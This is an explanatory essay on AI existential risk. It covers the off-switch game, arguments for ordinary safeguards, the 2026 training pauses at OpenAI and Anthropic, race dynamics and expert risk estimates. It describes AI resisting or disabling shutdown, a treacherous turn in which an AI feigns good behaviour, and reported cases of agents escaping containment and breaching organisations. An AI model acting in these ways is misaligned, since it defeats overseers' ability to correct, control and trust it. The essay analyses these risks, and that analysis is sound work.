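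Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give an AI a reason to keep its off-switch. In their game, an AI wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, and the person knows which it is.

| The AI's choice | Value if the action is good | Value if the action is bad | Expected value |
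|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The AI does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the person will use it only to prevent a mistake that the AI also wants to avoid.

An indifferent AI gains nothing by letting a person decide whether it can act. Suppose an action would make it 10 paperclips, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the person will allow it. Acting without asking gets the AI 10 paperclips, while asking gets it only 5 on average. More generally, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, if a person's decision is unrelated to what the AI values, letting the person decide can never be worth more to the AI than the better of acting and shutting down. An indifferent AI might still leave its off switch alone if it were likely to be caught disabling it.

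So their solution works for an AI that already shares people's interests, which premise 1 rules out. It is more useful for a milder problem, an AI with decent aims that is mistaken about the details. Even then, it depends on people making good decisions. Let p be the AI's estimate, above one half, of the chance that its action is good, and let q be the chance that the person judges the action correctly. With the same stakes of +10 and −10, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p + q − 1), so asking is better only if

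q > p

An AI that is 95 per cent sure of its action will therefore ignore a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, because the expected value of acting is 9 and that of asking is 8.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. A superintelligence might reasonably see all humans as it would see that child. They also acknowledge that an AI with another way to learn what people want might disable its off-switch, learn their wishes that way, and then decide for itself what to do.

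Designers could keep the AI less sure of what people want, but it would then be less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because an AI that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from, and an AI running a complicated project would have many. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are less than fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want, though this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

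Today's language models aren't built to maximise an uncertain estimate of anyone's utility, so these results apply to them only loosely. If a model accepts shutdown, it does so because of its training, and its designers have to test whether it would still accept shutdown in a new situation.

### The case for ordinary safeguards

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate puts too much weight on the AI's goals. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They also distinguish capability from power. However capable an AI is, it has power over a factory or a bank account only if it gets access to one, and people can decide how much access to give.

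The designers would rely on methods engineers already use for other dangerous systems. A company can give each AI only the permissions its job requires, keep records of what it does, and install switches that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. None of these safeguards requires the AI to care about people. Defenders could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers with AI exploit them.

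Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AIs to earn responsibility gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would withdraw and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

This is a strong reply to the idea that one badly worded instruction could end the world. It is weaker against the treacherous turn, because an AI that understood its situation would pretend to behave, and pay for the paperclips, until it could no longer be stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an AI with few permissions couldn't do much harm even if it was pretending. That answer depends on the limits holding, and several failed in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of environments that the company had built to contain them.

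They also doubt that AI will greatly surpass trained people at some of the skills a takeover would need. They predict, for example, that it won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't test this directly, since giving to charity isn't against anyone's interests in the relevant sense, but they make the prediction seem less likely to be right than it did in 2025.

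Their best point is that people don't have to hand over power. The companies' behaviour in 2026 is some of the first real evidence on whether people will.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What it stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Its higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
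| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | Postponed from November to January | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause 29 days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI may have decided sooner, since Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* dates the pause to July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced a pause a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations.

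OpenAI seems to have acted much faster in September. A research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September. The 11-day pause in training reported in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* would have begun the same day. However, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to incidents from the summer. If those were the reason, OpenAI took weeks or months to respond, though much of that time may have passed before it discovered them.

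OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to do this without its monitors noticing, and that it repaired the weaknesses before training resumed. Defenders used AI to find the weaknesses first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the result also means that OpenAI had been training its most capable models behind barriers that such models could get through.

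Outsiders had little chance to check any of this at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

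These pauses show that companies can stop when something goes wrong, even if it loses them money. But they were fairly easy cases, because the companies owned the machines, no model is known to have resisted, and customers could go on using the products they already had. Withdrawing a product that thousands of businesses rely on would be much harder.

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down since October but have not stopped. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on an Axios investigation in which staff at both companies described unreleased models that were more capable and harder to control. Some of these models may never be released to the public, but neither company has announced a general halt.

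On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company has used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

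The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, before it sold shares to the public. The post accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, though the delay can't have alarmed them much.

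### Who can afford to stop?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's commitment is therefore weakest when competition is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that long. But Amodei also wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it making AI safer, and six weeks is about 6 to 12 per cent of that time.

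Whether a company does better by stopping depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies are level, and that each values winning at 100, sharing the market at 50 and losing at 0. If either of them races, there is an extra 10 per cent chance of a disaster, which each counts as a loss of H. If the other company pauses,

racing is worth 100 − 0.1H, and pausing is worth 50

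so pausing is better when H is more than 500. If the other company races, the danger is there anyway, and pausing just gives up 50. A company that fears disaster enough will pause if it is sure that its rival has paused too, and otherwise it will race. A company that fears disaster less will race whatever its rival does, unless a law prevents it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, describes the first kind of company. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than a joint pause. It proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, if someone can verify that they have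 stopped.

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already asked for something similar in July, when they signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections, including that the signatories were naive about China and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The second objection is only partly fair, because someone can sensibly want a rule that binds everyone and still be unwilling to stop alone. But the signatories' companies could have let outsiders inspect their work without waiting for any government, and Anthropic didn't commit to that until September.

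In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to hold a technology back. Human cloning might make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, and countries didn't need an explicit agreement to avoid it. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. She adds that there is no advantage in being first to build an AI that would destroy whoever built it, and that people who understood this would need no more coordination to avoid building it than to avoid eating sand.

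That is true of an AI that everyone knows to be deadly. AI companies face a less obvious choice, because each new model has so far been profitable and nobody knows which one will be the first that could defeat them. AI also offers tens of billions of dollars a year, which cloning never did. Grace's other point, that people tend to treat a delay as worthless if it can't last forever, is stronger. Even a few months could be enough to finish a safety test or repair a monitor.

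Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the United States might lose a race, might provoke a war by racing, or might win and then lose control of the AI. An indifferent AI would be just as dangerous if an American company developed it. They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so American haste could cause the rivalry used to justify it.

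A similar problem arises between companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, because good researchers want to work there and competitors then copy it. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is also encouraging others to race to superintelligence, and that even its own safety practices are far from adequate.

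Both companies now want common limits but disagree about who should set them. OpenAI favours an agreement among laboratories, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that laboratories use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

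Amodei would rather have a law that lets public agencies or licensed testers block a model. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Even if AI did the rest of the work instantly, this wait would allow only four to six rounds of self-improvement a year. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26.

A waiting period won't slow a company that secretly ignores it. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which may let those evaluators confirm whether it follows its own rule. A joint pause would require similar access at every leading laboratory, in China as well as the United States.

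## How likely do researchers think the catastrophe is?

Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from far below 1 per cent to near certainty. Many researchers break the argument into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the probability that, by 2070, AIs will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have.

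### Carlsmith's six premises

The AIs in Carlsmith's argument must outperform the best humans at some work that brings power, such as hacking or persuasion. They must also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. They needn't be superintelligent or completely indifferent to people. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
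|---|---|---|
| People can build such AIs at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

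Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021 and said he might add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking AIs, so it doesn't directly update the earlier figures.

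AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers would raise his estimate to 9.9 per cent. Thorstad attacks the third and fourth premises because he thinks the case for severe misalignment and power-seeking is too weak. His argument is a reason to lower both numbers but doesn't show by how much. Halving both would cut Carlsmith's original estimate to 1.3 per cent.

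Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimates from reviewers who used his framework varied far more, with the highest roughly a million times the lowest.

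### Is it a mistake to multiply?

Yudkowsky calls this kind of calculation the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". His standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. But a candidate who had cleared the first three hurdles would have proved stronger than Silver thought, so his chances at the rest should have been well above 50 per cent. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps happened.

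They also avoid extreme numbers. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent for any premise can't give the conclusion more than 53 per cent with six premises, or 12 per cent with twenty, even if the conclusion is almost certain. And a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepts this last point and calls his estimate a lower bound.

He tried to check for these biases by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 4.6 per cent. But he deliberately made his figures consistent across the versions, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that the first answer was right.

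Multiplying probabilities can also overstate the risk if each one is a little too high. Cutting all six of Carlsmith's numbers by a tenth would nearly halve the result, to 2.7 per cent. He gives two reasons to suspect his numbers are too high. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, and detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong. One of his reviewers thought he had underestimated how easily people could contain a dangerous AI in a world that already had many other advanced AIs.

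Despite these biases, breaking the argument into steps still helps show which step someone doubts. Using fewer premises doesn't remove the uncertainty.

### Asking how humanity would survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead what would have to happen for people to be safe. They describe four possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
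- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- Alignment: powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If a, b, c and d are the chances that each succeeds, given that the ones before it have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

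Someone who gives each possibility a 10 per cent chance gets a 66 per cent risk of destruction. At 50 per cent each, the risk is about 6 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 0.01 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think that 90 per cent is far too confident, and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. They point out that someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that neither plateau happens can keep the risk below 5 per cent only by giving at least a 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight will succeed.

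*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes Cappelen and colleagues' approach as a reversal of the usual debate, because it starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways to be saved. This puts more pressure on sceptics to explain why they expect to survive, but the risk is still calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several conditions for disaster. An optimist also needs less confidence than Cappelen and colleagues suggest, because giving each of the four ways of surviving a 53 per cent chance is enough to bring the risk below 5 per cent.

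A better reason for worry is that the safeguards may fail together. Oversight matters most when alignment has already failed, and an AI with hostile or indifferent goals might be hiding them. Someone who thinks oversight has a good chance of working on AIs in general should therefore give it a lower chance of working on a misaligned one.

The same problem affects a much lower estimate, from a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer gives a 90 per cent chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training will leave them catastrophically misaligned, and a 30 per cent chance that better methods will then fail too. If all that happens, there is a 40 per cent chance that no near-disaster will persuade people to shut the AIs down, and an 80 per cent chance that the AIs will be able to kill or disempower everyone. Together these give

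0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

But if ordinary training failed, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, and so that better methods would fail too. If the chance of their failing were 70 per cent instead of 30, the total would be 6 per cent.

### What is each number about?

These estimates aren't all about the same event. In 2022, a forecasting tournament asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) about extinction caused by AI. A 2023 survey asked researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a question about extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

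| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | No date | Near certain |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AIs seeking power | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy through AI | A few thousand years | At least 5% |
| The book's reviewer | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | No date | 2.6% |
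| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.4% (median) |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | 25% (median) |

Yudkowsky and Soares could believe the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and still think a worldwide ban had a good chance of preventing superintelligence. The reviewer's estimate is comparable with theirs only if it assumes that the AI gets built, and that assumption raises it only from 2.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent. So the two sides do disagree about what would happen after it is built.

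The reviewer separately puts the chance of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 per cent, three times the figure for misaligned AI. Cappelen and colleagues include misuse by terrorists in their total, while Carlsmith leaves out AIs that put the wrong people in power. Because these estimates cover different dangers, they are not competing estimates of one "probability of doom".

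The period an estimate covers also matters. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, stress that they are considering failures over thousands of years. A 5 per cent risk over such a long period is a much weaker claim than a 5 per cent risk by 2070, unless most of the danger comes early.

### Why surveys don't settle it

The leaders surveyed in 2026 had mostly chosen their careers because they took these risks seriously, so their high median isn't surprising. Some had read memos circulated for the meeting before they answered, and the group had read many of the same arguments elsewhere, so their 59 answers are much weaker evidence than 59 independent judgements would be. Among AI researchers, selection could lower the estimates, since people who thought their work might kill everyone would have a reason to leave the field.

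Respondents also disagree widely, which a median does not show. The 59 leaders' answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90 per cent of estimates for extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding the seven people who answered zero.

Respondents may not be judging the same outcome. One of the 59 put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Wording also affected the answers in the 2023 survey. The median rose to 10 per cent when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, although this can't be more likely than AI causing the same outcome in any way. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the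 increase suggests that the estimates aren't reliable.

The biggest problem is that nobody has a track record of predicting events like this. Forecasters become reliable by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong, and they can't do that with human extinction. Superforecasters have done well on questions about politics and economics that resolve within a year or two, but they have badly underestimated AI progress. That gives us less reason to trust their low estimate, though being wrong about how fast AI improves doesn't mean they are wrong about whether it will kill people.

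### Which premises divide the two sides?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied people's reasons rather than their numerical estimates. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, released from April 2018 to March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then paired arguments from opposite sides and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

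The last column of this table shows how much disagreement there would be about each kind of claim if people disagreed about it in proportion to how often they made it.

| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 39% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts, and few are about values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block harmful AIs the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of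 bugs for a century or more. They disagree about how fast AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a serious failure, and these disputes are mostly about premise 5.

The speakers also disagree about premises 1 and 2. Pessimists most often argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Optimists most often reply that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Some add that because AI is designed rather than evolved, it lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. The first reply may only show that the danger is further off, and the second doesn't address the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on evolved drives.

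The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, and about three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to supply. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the extraction seems fairly reliable. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which experts from both sides spent months discussing AI risk. They too differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

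Koçak and colleagues hope that new evidence can narrow such disagreements. But the experts in the earlier project barely came closer to agreeing, and the incidents of 2026 may not help much. Someone who shares LeCun's view can say that people found the misbehaving agents and fixed the faults, while someone who shares Yampolskiy's can say that those agents were too weak to do irreversible damage.
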